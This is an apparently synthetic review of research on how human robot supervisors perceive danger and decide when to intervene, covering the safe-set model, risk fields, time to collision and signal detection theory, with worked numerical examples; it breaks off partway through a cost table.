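# How people who supervise robots judge danger and decide when to intervene

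## What a robot supervisor does and the errors a supervisor can make

A robot supervisor is a person who oversees one or more robots that act on their own, and who may stop, correct or take over from them. People do this work on factory floors, in undersea and space operations, and more recently on public roads. Most of the time the robots need no intervention, but it is hard to recognise early enough when they do, often from little more than how a robot is moving.

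*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) reduced the job to a small simulation. Several vehicles drive back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. A vehicle detects the obstacle and steers around it in 80% of encounters, and fails to detect it and drives on in the other 20%. The screen doesn't show whether a vehicle has detected an obstacle, so the supervisor has to judge from the vehicle's path, and a vehicle that turns late looks for a while like one that will never turn. The supervisor can remove an obstacle before a crash, but loses half as many points for doing so as for a crash. A new obstacle then appears somewhere else, so trying to clear the whole screen is a losing strategy.

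### Supervisory control

The person at that screen never steers the robot, an arrangement engineers call *supervisory control*. The term rests on an analogy that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Ferrell drew in 1967 to a manager who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition drawn from a workshop of nine specialists, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it. The computer closes a control loop through its sensors, its actuators and the surroundings, which means that it measures the effect of an action and corrects the next one without waiting for a person. A looser definition also includes computers that only translate an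 operator's commands into detailed movements or condense data for display.

In direct remote control, or teleoperation, a person watches what the machine does and continually corrects its movements. The first modern teleoperators, which Goertz developed at Argonne National Laboratory around 1945, were mechanical arms inside a radioactive cell that copied an operator's hand movements. This works well when the operator sees the result at once. Over a long signal path, such as the one to the Moon, the operator sees each movement late and has to move a little, stop, and wait for the result. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervisory control offered a way around the delay, because the operator sends a goal and the distant machine reacts to its own surroundings. It helped even without a delay, because a machine that is about to drop an object has to react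 faster than a distant person can. It could also allow many robots to be supervised from one command station, a prospect that recurs in much of the later research.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five repeating steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is nearly the whole task for the person watching the vehicles, who can easily see where a vehicle is but must work out whether it has detected the obstacle.

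An *intervention* is any act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or takes over from a robot, or removes a hazard from its path. It can be very slight, as in Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. It can also mean returning to direct control and driving the robot by hand until the trouble has passed.

### Who decides when the supervisor takes over

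The simulated vehicles never call for help, so the supervisor has to notice when one needs it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement *human-gated* because the person decides when autonomous control stops. In a *robot-gated* arrangement, the robot's software decides this and requests a person.

Both human-gated and robot-gated systems are now used to train robots as well as to keep them safe. In Sirius, a human-gated system for robot manipulation, the operator takes over at difficult moments during deployment, and the recorded takeovers help retrain the robot. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-gated system, requests help when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, while staying within a budget of human interventions. Sirius-Fleet applies the robot-gated approach to a whole fleet, predicting failures and relaxing its thresholds as the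 robots improve. Wan and colleagues point out that requests must come early enough to prevent failures but be selective enough to spare the person's effort.

In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving as many arithmetic problems as they could. They either steered the robot directly or set a trail of waypoints for it to follow, and it occasionally got stuck. When the robot gave no signal, people were significantly slower to notice and deal with a stopped robot if it was following waypoints than if they were steering it. When the robot requested help with an audible alarm and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared.

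A stopped robot is an easy case, however, because software can detect that the wheels are not turning. A vehicle that has failed to detect an obstacle has nothing to trigger a request for help, though this is when the supervisor most needs one. With robot-gating, the supervisor therefore does not have to watch as much, but must still look for failures that the robot cannot detect.

A method can also combine the two arrangements. HG-DAgger, which Wan and colleagues describe, starts out human-gated, with a driver taking over from a self-driving system whenever the driver judges the state unsafe. The method then uses those takeovers to set a threshold on the system's uncertainty, so that the trained system can flag similar states by itself. If the driver was too cautious, the system's warnings will presumably be somewhat too cautious as well.

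### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

A supervisor who decides that a vehicle will not turn in time is making a prediction based on what is usually called a *mental model*, an internal picture of how the robot works. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. According to *What are mental models?*, each model in that theory stands for a single possibility, and an inference gets harder as the reasoner has to consider more models.

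Johnson-Laird's followers reject the comparison of mental models to a physics engine, arguing that a physics engine cannot directly represent negation or "either–or". Research on robots has mostly accepted the comparison. McPherson and colleagues assume that a supervisor runs a rough mental simulation of the vehicle's motion, using an internal model of its dynamics that may differ from the true dynamics. This view seems more natural for predicting whether something will hit a wall, and it is closer to Craik's.

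In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman draws on observations of people using machines to argue that mental models must be functional but need not be accurate. Norman also describes these models as incomplete, unstable and hard for people to "run". Norman asked experienced users of pocket calculators to think aloud as they worked. They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing before a new problem. The extra presses took almost no effort and saved the users from having to remember which machines needed clearing. A supervisor who stops every robot that comes near a wall may similarly be applying one simple rule in place of detailed knowledge of each robot, though stopping a robot is seldom as harmless as pressing a button.

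In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) define mental models as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They warn that if the term covered everything a person knows, research would find only that people need to know something to do their jobs. Of these three uses, prediction matters most in supervision.

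It is hard to find out what a particular supervisor's model contains, because people often cannot describe it and what they describe may contradict what they do. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest asking operators how probable each response by the system is for each action they could take, then comparing their answers with what happens. A second method is to vary people's training and observe the effects. Rouse and Morris recount an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which people who had first controlled a system by hand were later better at monitoring it than people who had trained only by monitoring. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had come to rely on different information. (McPherson and colleagues likewise let each participant drive a vehicle from the keyboard for a minute before supervising.) A third method is to assume some form of model and adjust it until it reproduces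 the person's behaviour. Rouse and Morris are sceptical of this method because a close fit makes the assumed model useful for prediction but does not establish that the person has that model. The same caution applies to any method that infers a supervisor's beliefs from when the supervisor intervenes.

*Situation awareness*, unlike a mental model, is knowledge of what is happening now. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition includes perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The projection draws on a mental model, so the two overlap, but they can fail separately. A supervisor may know where a vehicle is and how fast it is going, yet wrongly expect a crash because they think it turns more slowly than it does. Another supervisor may know how the vehicles turn but be looking at the wrong side of the screen.

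*Trust* is the supervisor's attitude that the robot will do its task in an uncertain situation. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, which may differ from the system's actual trustworthiness. Other factors also affect whether a supervisor intervenes, so an observer cannot tell the reason from the behaviour alone. Operators may step in too often because they distrust a system that has failed before, because they do not understand what it will do if left alone, or because they like to be involved. They may step in too rarely because the system has always done well or because they forget.

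### Four outcomes and two kinds of false alarm

A supervisor either intervenes or does not, and the robot either would or would not have handled the situation on its own, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The robot would have failed alone | The robot would have coped alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor steps in** | Needed intervention | Unneeded intervention |
| **The supervisor holds back** | Miss | Correct restraint |

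The table has no place for a supervisor who steps in too late, and using it requires agreement on what counts as failure. A crash clearly counts, but a robot stuck in a maze is in no danger and still will not finish its task. Whether it "needed" help depends on how long people were willing to wait. The table also does not show whether the supervisor reasoned well. An unneeded intervention can be a sensible decision given the information available, especially when a crash would be much worse than a rescue.

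Researchers often use "false alarm" or "false positive" for both a supervisor's unneeded intervention and a machine's error, which causes confusion. When McPherson and colleagues count false positives, they count people who removed an obstacle that the vehicles had already detected. Goodrich and colleagues use "false alarms" for warnings that a machine gives without cause, which they say can make warnings much less effective. From here on, *unneeded intervention* means the supervisor's error, and *false alert* means a warning or request for help that a machine gives without cause. A false alert can lead to an unneeded intervention, as when a robot requests help it does not need and the supervisor takes over. "Miss" can likewise mean either a supervisor's failure to step in when the robot needed help or a warning system's failure to give a needed warning.

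### Knowing what the robot would have done

The columns of the table depend on what the robot would have done alone, which can be observed only if the supervisor does not intervene. When a safety driver brakes, the log records the car's position and speed and the moment of braking, but it cannot show what would have happened in the next few seconds if the driver had not braked. Misses therefore tend to show up in field data as collisions, while nothing in the log distinguishes unneeded interventions from needed ones. Standard incident reports do not fill this gap. Sheridan and Hennessy found that they routinely lack the data for characterising how person and machine performed together, and that reconstructing an operator's decision takes both a documented record of events and an interview soon afterwards.

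A simulation can help show what would have happened without an intervention. McPherson and colleagues knew which obstacles each vehicle had detected, and the vehicles could avoid any obstacle they detected. The researchers could therefore count an intervention as unnecessary whenever all the nearby vehicles had already detected the obstacle that the supervisor removed. This rule slightly undercounts errors because it excludes the removal of an obstacle that a vehicle had not detected but would have avoided by luck. A simulation that saves its state can more directly test whether an intervention was needed, by continuing from the moment of the intervention without the supervisor.

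For a real robot, the nearest substitute is to generate the run that never happened, using a simulator or a world model (a learned system that produces video of what would follow from a robot's actions). This works only if the generated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have, which Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation. A person has to judge this by eye because there is no real run to compare. Errors in the generated run can also distort how the supervisor is assessed. For example, if it shows the robot coping where it would have crashed, a necessary rescue is recorded as unneeded.

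Researchers have studied supervisors' errors through theories of perceived danger, laboratory experiments, field exercises with teams of robots, and questionnaires about trust. In simulated tasks, they can count unneeded interventions exactly, but nobody gets hurt when a vehicle crashes. Logs and crash reports from deployed vehicles and robots cover work with real consequences, but researchers can usually, at best, estimate the number of unneeded interventions from them.

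## Theories of how people picture danger in a moving robot

Whether a supervisor intervenes unnecessarily depends on what they expect the robot to do in the next few seconds. Most theories of how people form these expectations come from research on falling objects or driving. The safe-set model of McPherson and colleagues draws on both and is directly about supervisors. The theories differ mainly on whether people need to picture what the robot is able to do to judge danger, or can judge it from distance and speed alone.

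### Simulating what happens next

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people judge physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. The person estimates where objects are, then applies rough physical rules in short time steps until an outcome appears. Because vision gives only approximate positions, the person runs the simulation several times from slightly different starting points and combines the outcomes.

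In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The researchers' model allowed for errors in block position of about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and for a nudge about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation with no uncertainty about positions or forces. Part of the difference came from delicately balanced towers. One of these would have stood, but almost any tower resembling it would have fallen, and people rated it among the least stable. A robot that is going to narrowly clear a wall is a similar case. If the theory is right, even a supervisor who knows exactly how the robot turns should see danger there, and will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

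The same simulation also predicted which way towers would fall, and for 89% of towers its prediction was within 45 degrees of people's average answer. It also worked for blocks of different weights and for tables with obstacles along their edges. Rules based on visible features, such as a tower's height, did worse in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgment rested on roughly three to seven simulated runs. That is very few for judging an unlikely crash. If a robot has a one-in-ten chance of hitting something, five independent runs will contain no crash 59% of the time.

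Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, studied why people are uncertain about how objects will move. Their participants predicted the path of a moving object that went out of sight and bounced. Neither simple heuristics nor a model without noise in the imagined motion could reproduce the answers. The answers also leaned towards places where people expected the object to end up. If imagined motion is noisy, errors should build up with each simulated step, so supervisors should disagree more about a robot still some way from an obstacle than about one that has nearly reached it.

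There are alternatives to the simulation theory. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seemed to rely on a direct and rather inflexible link between what they saw and how they responded. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on many tasks, but notes that sufficiently general rules might do equally well. Battaglia and colleagues themselves found signs that people fall back on rules of thumb when a simulation would need too much time or precision. Someone watching many robots seems likely to do this often. According to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, people can typically track three or four moving objects as a set, but only one or two if they must also remember which is which or what each has been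 doing.

The theory is also harder to apply to robots than to falling blocks, because a robot's path depends on what its software does next, and the supervisor has to guess that too. People make such guesses readily, but not always objectively. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Saerbeck and Bartneck in which people watched a Roomba vacuum cleaner move with different accelerations and curves, and all but one used emotional adjectives to describe its behaviour. A supervisor can avoid guessing what the robot will do by asking instead what it *could* do, and whether that would be enough. The oldest theory in this area takes this approach.

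### The field of safe travel

Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, held that a driver sees the road as a "field of safe travel", which they defined as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". Obstacles and the car's limited ability to turn at speed both reduce the field. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) recounts that they thought the field existed objectively, whether or not the driver was aware of it. In this view, driving skill depends largely on how well the perceived field matches the real one.

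Gibson and Crooks expressed the idea as a number, the *field-zone ratio*, which is the depth of the field ahead divided by the shortest distance in which the car can stop. A driver with 60 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of 30 metres has a ratio of 2. They expected drivers to keep their ratio constant, and concluded that better brakes alone would not make driving safer. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 20 metres, the driver soon learns this and accepts 40 metres of clear road.

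The theory predicts that whether a gap looks safe or dangerous to a supervisor depends on what the supervisor believes the robot can do, so one who learns that a robot turns tightly should let it go closer to walls. But a supervisor at a screen has to infer what the robot can do, whereas a driver can feel a car's abilities through the seat and pedals. Appearance is a poor guide. Shavit notes that two vehicles with identical outer dimensions may differ in wheelbase and steering limit, which determine how tightly they turn.

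In *The Field of Safe Motion*, the Waymo researchers Johnson, Engström and Victor write that the field of safe travel has stayed conceptual for almost 90 years. The paper makes it calculable by combining it with *reachability analysis*, a method for working out which states a moving system can reach. The model tests whether a driver still has a collision-free way out, given what the driver can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. Because the model is a standard for assessing driving, it describes the objective field. McPherson and colleagues apply reachability analysis to the perceived field.

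### The driver's risk field

Drivers worry about some parts of the road more than others, and a set of possible paths does not show these differences. To measure them, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, placed obstacles at 77 positions in front of a simulated car, at seven distances and eleven sideways offsets. They recorded how much risk drivers said they felt and how far the drivers turned the wheel. The resulting *driver's risk field* is highest close to the car and decreases with distance ahead and to the side.

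Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink's *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (2020) turns the field into a formula. The field runs along the path the car would take if the driver held the wheel still. At distance s along that path, its height is p(s − vt)², where v is the car's speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and p sets the steepness. The height reaches zero at distance vt, so a faster car has a longer field, and the height at the car itself rises with the square of speed. The field also widens with distance and with sharper steering. The model calculates the driver's perceived risk by multiplying the field at each point of the road by the penalty assigned to whatever is there, then adding up the results. The simulated driver aims for a chosen speed while keeping this sum below a personal limit.

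The sum grows when there is danger on both sides, unlike a measure of distance to the nearest obstacle. The model therefore shifts sideways when parked cars line one side of the lane, but slows down more when they line both. Kolekar and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Dunning and colleagues, in which participants steered away from water towards grass, and went more slowly when there was water on both sides.

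The model's parameters came from a single 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and another ten times at a higher speed. The model's behaviour mostly followed the same trends as published findings on seven kinds of situation, including bends, narrow lanes, car-following and oncoming traffic. Since the roads and drivers in those studies differed from the simulated ones, the comparison is a better test of the direction of each effect than of its size. One obvious failing was that the model did not fully return to its own lane after overtaking, because the lane it had moved into was empty and the risk stayed within its limit.

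Two results on automated driving bring the risk field closer to the supervisor's job than studies of steering do. On a test track, Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, found that the metric correlated with perceived risk in both automated and manual driving. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) credits a metric of this type with predicting when drivers take over from an automated car. The people in both cases were sitting in the car. Someone supervising from a remote screen cannot be hurt and does not feel the car brake or swerve, so their risk field may have a different shape.

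### Time to collision

*Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot 6 units from a wall and closing at 3 units per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The simplest theory of perceived danger is that people act when this time drops below some fixed value. They don't need to know anything about the robot's abilities to do this, so they would treat an agile robot and a clumsy one alike.

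Some driving data fit the idea that people act at a fixed time to collision. In a test-track study by Van der Horst, which Kolekar and colleagues describe, drivers who approached an obstacle faster also braked harder. A fixed time would produce this pattern, because a driver who always brakes τ seconds before impact needs a deceleration of v/(2τ) to stop in time, which rises with speed. But an on-road study by Chen and colleagues found that drivers began to overtake at a longer time to collision when the car ahead was going faster, so no single value fits even overtaking. A 2005 experiment by Fajen is stronger evidence against the idea. Shavit reports that Fajen found people scaled their visually guided braking to the maximum deceleration available to them, which they would have no reason to do if they responded only to time to collision.

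Still, it would be rash to discard the cue. Fajen's participants controlled the braking themselves, but a supervisor who is watching several robots and knows little about how any of them turns may have no better cue to use.

### From forbidden states to the supervisor's safe set

McPherson and colleagues combine mental simulation with the idea that danger depends on what the robot can do. Their simulated vehicles are Dubins cars, which can steer but not stop. They travel at a constant speed of 3 and can change heading by at most 1 radian per unit of time. A vehicle's *state* is its position and heading.

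The derivation begins with the *forbidden states*, K, in which the robot is touching an obstacle. A robot just short of a wall and driving straight at it is still outside K, but it will crash however it steers. The *backward-reachable set* contains K and every state, like this one, from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding K. All other states form the *safe set*, Ω. From any state in Ω, some way of steering keeps the robot out of K.

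To find where the boundary lies, one first chooses a function l(x) that is negative in forbidden states and positive elsewhere. Distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it, will do. The *value function* V(x) is then the lowest figure that l reaches on the robot's future path from state x, if the robot steers as well as possible and any disturbance, such as wind, acts as harmfully as possible. If V(x) is 2, a robot steered perfectly from x would never come closer than 2 units to an obstacle. If V(x) is negative, even perfect steering cannot guarantee an escape. The function satisfies

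min { l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of [∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d)] } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x).

Here f describes how the robot moves, u is its steering, d is the disturbance and T is the end of the period considered. The first term inside the braces keeps V from exceeding the robot's current clearance. The second is used to calculate V backward in time from T, with the steering raising V and the disturbance lowering it. The backward-reachable set is where V is below zero, and Ω is where V is zero or more.

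Some automatic safety controllers leave the robot alone until V drops to zero, then apply the best avoiding manoeuvre. McPherson and colleagues noticed that supervisors do something similar, and modelled the supervisor as such a controller, but one whose V may be wrong. The supervisor has an internal model of the robot's movement, fₛ, which may differ from the true f. The same calculation with fₛ in place of f gives the supervisor's value function, Vₛ. The supervisor may also want a safety margin, μ. The supervisor's safe set Ωₛ therefore consists of the states where Vₛ is at least μ, and the supervisor steps in when a robot reaches the edge of this set.

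Real people are less consistent, so the model shifts the threshold from μ at each judgment by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This noise represents errors of perception and variation in reaction time. A supervisor can intervene unnecessarily wherever Vₛ has fallen to their threshold while the true V is still positive. In Gibson and Crooks's terms, the perceived field is smaller than the real one.

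McPherson and colleagues wanted a model that would predict interventions well enough for robots to act on it. They say they did not try to verify people's exact cognitive processes, so using the model does not require believing that supervisors solve differential equations in their heads.

### Estimating the safe set from interventions

The researcher can't see the supervisor's model or margin, only where the robot was each time the supervisor stepped in. If Vₛ were known, the researcher could compute its value at each of the p intervention points. If the supervisor aimed to step in when Vₛ equaled μ and missed by a random amount each time, the best estimate of μ is the mean of those values, and the best estimate of σ² is their average squared distance from that mean.

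Because Vₛ is unknown, McPherson and colleagues computed a candidate value function for each of a range of maximum turn rates between 0 and 3. For each candidate, they found the best μ and σ and calculated how probable the observed interventions would be under that combination. They kept the candidate with the highest probability. With normally distributed noise, the maximum probability for each candidate is (2πeσ²)^(−p/2), so the chosen candidate is the one with the smallest σ, which represents the belief about the robot under which the supervisor has been most consistent.

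The estimation can also exclude implausible answers. The researchers ruled out negative margins, which would mean the supervisor waits until a crash already seems unavoidable. They also described a version that excludes any candidate more agile than the real robot.

### A worked example

Take a robot with speed 3 and maximum turn rate 1, driving straight at a long wall. Its tightest turn is a circle whose radius is speed divided by turn rate, which is 3. In swinging round from facing the wall to running alongside it, the robot moves 3 units closer, so it has to start turning at least 3 units away. A supervisor who believes the turn rate is 0.75 pictures a circle of radius 4, and expects the robot to turn by 4 units at the latest. (0.75 is also the rate that the method picked for one participant in the 2018 experiment.)

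Suppose this supervisor watches five head-on approaches and steps in at 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0 units. The mean is 4.6 and the population standard deviation is about 0.28. A robot that begins its turn at its true limit of 3 units would trigger all five interventions, although it was never in danger. Turning at 4.6 units would still be too late to prevent about half of them. Turning at two standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.2 units, should prevent nearly all of them.

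It is less clear what turning radius the supervisor believes the robot has. For a head-on approach, V is the distance to the wall minus the turning radius. If the supervisor knows the true radius of 3, the five values of V run from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6. If the supervisor believes the radius is 4, they run from 0.2 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.6. Both sets have a standard deviation of 0.28, so both explanations fit equally well. The supervisor may picture the robot correctly and want 1.6 units to spare, or may think it turns less sharply than it does and want only 0.6. More head-on approaches would not help separate these explanations, because a larger believed radius and a larger margin move the stopping point away from the wall in exactly the same way. The data only count against believed turn rates below about 0.65, which would require a negative margin.

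Oblique approaches can separate the effect of the turning radius from that of a deliberate margin. A robot that meets the wall at an angle a (90° being head-on) must turn through a to run alongside it, and moves R(1 − cos a) closer to the wall while turning, where R is the turning radius. The radius therefore matters less at smaller angles, while a deliberate margin stays the same size at every angle. The table gives the average distance from the wall at which three supervisors would step in. All three would step in at the same distance when the robot approaches head-on. The last one ignores turning and acts at a fixed time to collision of 1.53 seconds, taking the robot's speed as 3 units per second.

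| Angle to the wall | Believes turn rate is 1, margin 1.6 | Believes turn rate is 0.75, margin 0.6 | Acts at 1.53 seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (head-on) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 60° | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 30° | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Suppose the supervisor then sees five approaches at 60° and intervenes at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0 units. With a believed turn rate of 0.75, the values again run from 0.2 to 1.0, and σ over all ten interventions remains 0.28. With a turn rate of 1, the head-on values average 1.6 but the oblique ones average 1.1, and σ rises to 0.38. The ten interventions are about 18 times as probable under the mistaken belief (0.75) as under the accurate one (1).

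The distinction affects how often supervisors intervene unnecessarily. A supervisor might know the turn rate and want the 1.6 units, while the researchers, who have only head-on data, settle on 0.75. Their robot would then turn at what it calculates to be two standard deviations early, which at 60° is about 3.2 units from the wall. This supervisor steps in at 3.1 units on average, so about two in five approaches at that angle would still draw an unneeded intervention, compared with about one in 40 head-on.

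The example treats the robot as a point. A real vehicle's outer front corner swings wider than its rear axle, by an amount that can be calculated from Shavit's geometry. If the turning radius is 3 units, the body is 1 unit wide and the nose is 1 unit ahead of the rear axle, the corner sweeps a circle of radius √(1² + 3.5²), or about 3.6. The rear axle then has to be 3.6 units from the wall when the turn begins, rather than 3. A researcher who ignored the vehicle's body would mistakenly attribute the extra 0.6 to the supervisor's caution.

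### Why a robot that respects the supervisor's safe set causes no unneeded interventions

McPherson and colleagues use the model to prove that an idealized, noise-free supervisor never makes an unneeded intervention if every robot treats the edge of the supervisor's safe set Ωₛ as its own limit. A robot that has detected an obstacle applies the best avoiding manoeuvre when it reaches that edge, and so stays inside Ωₛ. If the supervisor intervenes because a robot is outside Ωₛ, that robot has therefore not detected the obstacle. The proof relies on their definition of an unneeded intervention as one where the robot had already detected the obstacle.

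The proof also implies that if the robots normally turn at the supervisor's boundary, a robot crossing it means something is wrong. The supervisor can see this from the robot's motion, without any extra display.

Noise weakens the guarantee. As the worked example showed, a robot that turns exactly at the edge will still alarm the supervisor about half the time. Turning earlier, with a buffer of 2σ beyond μ, should avoid over 97% of the states at which the supervisor previously stepped in. A larger buffer can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100%, but the robots take wider detours. The 97% figure is also calculated as if each intervention resulted from a single judgment. A supervisor who looks several times as the robot approaches has several chances to be alarmed, and will tend to act on the first alarm.

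In the 2018 user study, supervisors made fewer unneeded interventions with robots that used fitted safe sets than with robots that turned at the true limit. This result supports the model's predictions about behaviour.

### Overestimating the robot

The proof requires a *conservative* supervisor, meaning one who sees every truly unsafe state as unsafe. Wherever V is zero or less, Vₛ must be μ or less. A supervisor who believes that the robot can turn at a rate of 1.5 pictures a turning radius of 2 and, with a margin of 0.3, will step in 2.3 units from the wall. The robot needed 3 units, so this is a miss by the supervisor, and a robot that adopted the same boundary would drive into the wall.

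Such supervisors may not be rare. Ososky and colleagues argue that people form mental models of robots quickly, from superficial features such as shape, and that an incomplete or inaccurate model may lead them to overestimate what a robot can do. They cite a study by Kiesler and Goetz in which people's ratings of a robot's reliability changed with its appearance. In the 2018 experiment, the practice drive probably improved participants' mental models, and McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted safe set was not conservative. The experiment therefore shows how the method works for cautious supervisors, but not how common less cautious ones are.

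The proof has a gap when a generous safety margin hides a supervisor's overestimate of how tightly the robot can turn. Suppose a supervisor pictures a turning radius of 2 units but wants 1.5 units to spare. When the robot heads straight at the wall, this person intervenes at 3.5 units, earlier than the true limit of 3, and is conservative at every other angle as well. If the robot detects the wall and begins its tightest turn at 3.5 units, it will clear the wall by 0.5. But the supervisor expected a clearance of 1.5, sees the robot drifting wide of the imagined curve, and intervenes. The robot had detected the wall and was safe, so this is the kind of unneeded intervention the proof was supposed to rule out.

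The problem is the step where the robot "stays inside" Ωₛ. The robot can do so only if it can perform the manoeuvres the supervisor thinks it can, and overall conservatism does not ensure this. To satisfy this supervisor, the robot would have to start turning at 4.5. The problem disappears if the supervisor never overestimates the turn rate, since a robot that can turn at a rate of 1 can also turn at 0.75. McPherson and colleagues make that assumption in one version of their estimator. The exclusion rule in their experiment compared only the fitted sets, so a supervisor like this one could have passed it.

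### Danger that depends on more than the present state

In the model, Vₛ depends on the robot's position and heading. The model therefore treats two robots with the same position and heading as equally dangerous, even if one is already curving away from the wall and the other is driving straight on. A person would surely distinguish them, because the curving robot has evidently detected something. The driver's risk field also distinguishes them, because it bends with the steering.

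Adding the current turn rate to the state would fix this case but not the general problem, because a supervisor judging whether a robot has detected an obstacle can use everything it has done so far, including how it dealt with the last obstacle. Past failures may also affect current judgments. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang on a diagnostic aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 80%. People who experienced the fall rated the aid as less reliable than did people who had used an 80% reliable aid throughout. If robot supervisors react similarly, a crash may change a person's safe set, and a set fitted earlier the same day could be out of date.

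The fixed σ is doubtful for a related reason. Smith and Vul found that imagined motion is noisy, which suggests that the spread should depend on how far ahead the supervisor has to predict. If so, a supervisor who has to judge a slow-turning robot early would be less consistent than one who can wait, and a 2σ buffer fitted to short predictions would be too small for long ones.

### Obstacles that the supervisor and the robot see differently

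Vₛ is calculated from the forbidden states, on the assumption that the supervisor and the researcher agree on what these are. They are very unlikely to disagree when ten obstacles are marked on a screen, but outdoors a supervisor may mistake a shallow puddle for a deep one. The robot correctly doesn't treat the puddle as an obstacle and drives on, so it leaves the supervisor's safe set without any failure of detection. The supervisor then intervenes unnecessarily, even though the robot never "detected" anything. If the supervisor has not seen a hole, neither caution nor an accurate model of the robot's turning will help them keep the robot out of it.

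A supervisor may see that an obstacle is there but misjudge its size. A supervisor who imagines the obstacle's surface 1 unit further out behaves exactly like one who sees it correctly and wants 1 more unit of margin. This is true at every angle of approach, so the oblique trials that separate margin from agility can't separate margin from perceived size. To do that, the researcher would have to ask the supervisor where the obstacle ends, or vary how clearly its edges show.

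## Theories of when perceived danger leads to an intervention

Two supervisors can agree exactly on how a robot turns and how near it is to a wall, yet intervene at different moments. A supervisor who loses pay for every crash will act on weaker signs of danger than one who has to write a report after every intervention. Someone who has watched the robot fail all morning will probably intervene sooner than someone who has never seen it fail, and anyone who expects the next half-second to show whether the robot needs help has a reason to wait. The safe-set model combines these influences into one margin, μ, which researchers can estimate from behaviour without knowing what determines its value. Other theories try to explain what sets the threshold for intervening.

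### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people decide between two possible states from noisy evidence. For someone supervising a robot, the two states are that the robot has detected an obstacle or that it has missed it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* separates the effect on accuracy of how well the evidence distinguishes the states (*sensitivity*) from the effect of how cautiously the person sets the threshold for responding (the *criterion*).

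In the standard version, the supervisor's impression of danger is a single number, x, which varies from one encounter to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when the vehicle has seen the obstacle and d′ when it has not, so d′ measures sensitivity. The supervisor steps in whenever x is above the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more failures but produces more unneeded interventions. To reduce both missed failures and unneeded interventions, the supervisor needs a larger d′.

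The best criterion depends on how often robots fail and on what each outcome costs. Let p be the proportion of obstacles that the robots overlook, and r the cost of an intervention as a fraction of the cost of a crash. Stepping in costs r whether or not it was needed. Holding back costs 1 if the vehicle has overlooked the obstacle and nothing otherwise. Stepping in therefore pays when the probability of an overlooked obstacle exceeds r. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

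likelihood ratio > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) / p].

The likelihood ratio is how probable the robot's motion would be if it had overlooked the obstacle, divided by how probable it would be if it had seen it. In the game that McPherson and colleagues designed, p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 1 × 4 = 4. Intervening is justified only if the motion is at least four times as likely from a vehicle that has overlooked the obstacle as from one that has seen it. A new obstacle replaces each one the supervisor removes, so removing one brings no lasting safety that might justify intervening on weaker evidence.

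For a supervisor with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is d′/2 + ln(4)/d′, or about 1.69. The table shows what happens on average in 100 encounters, 20 of them with an overlooked obstacle. It counts a crash as 1 and a removal as 0.5.

| Rule | Failures caught | Unneeded interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step in | 0 | 0 | 20 |
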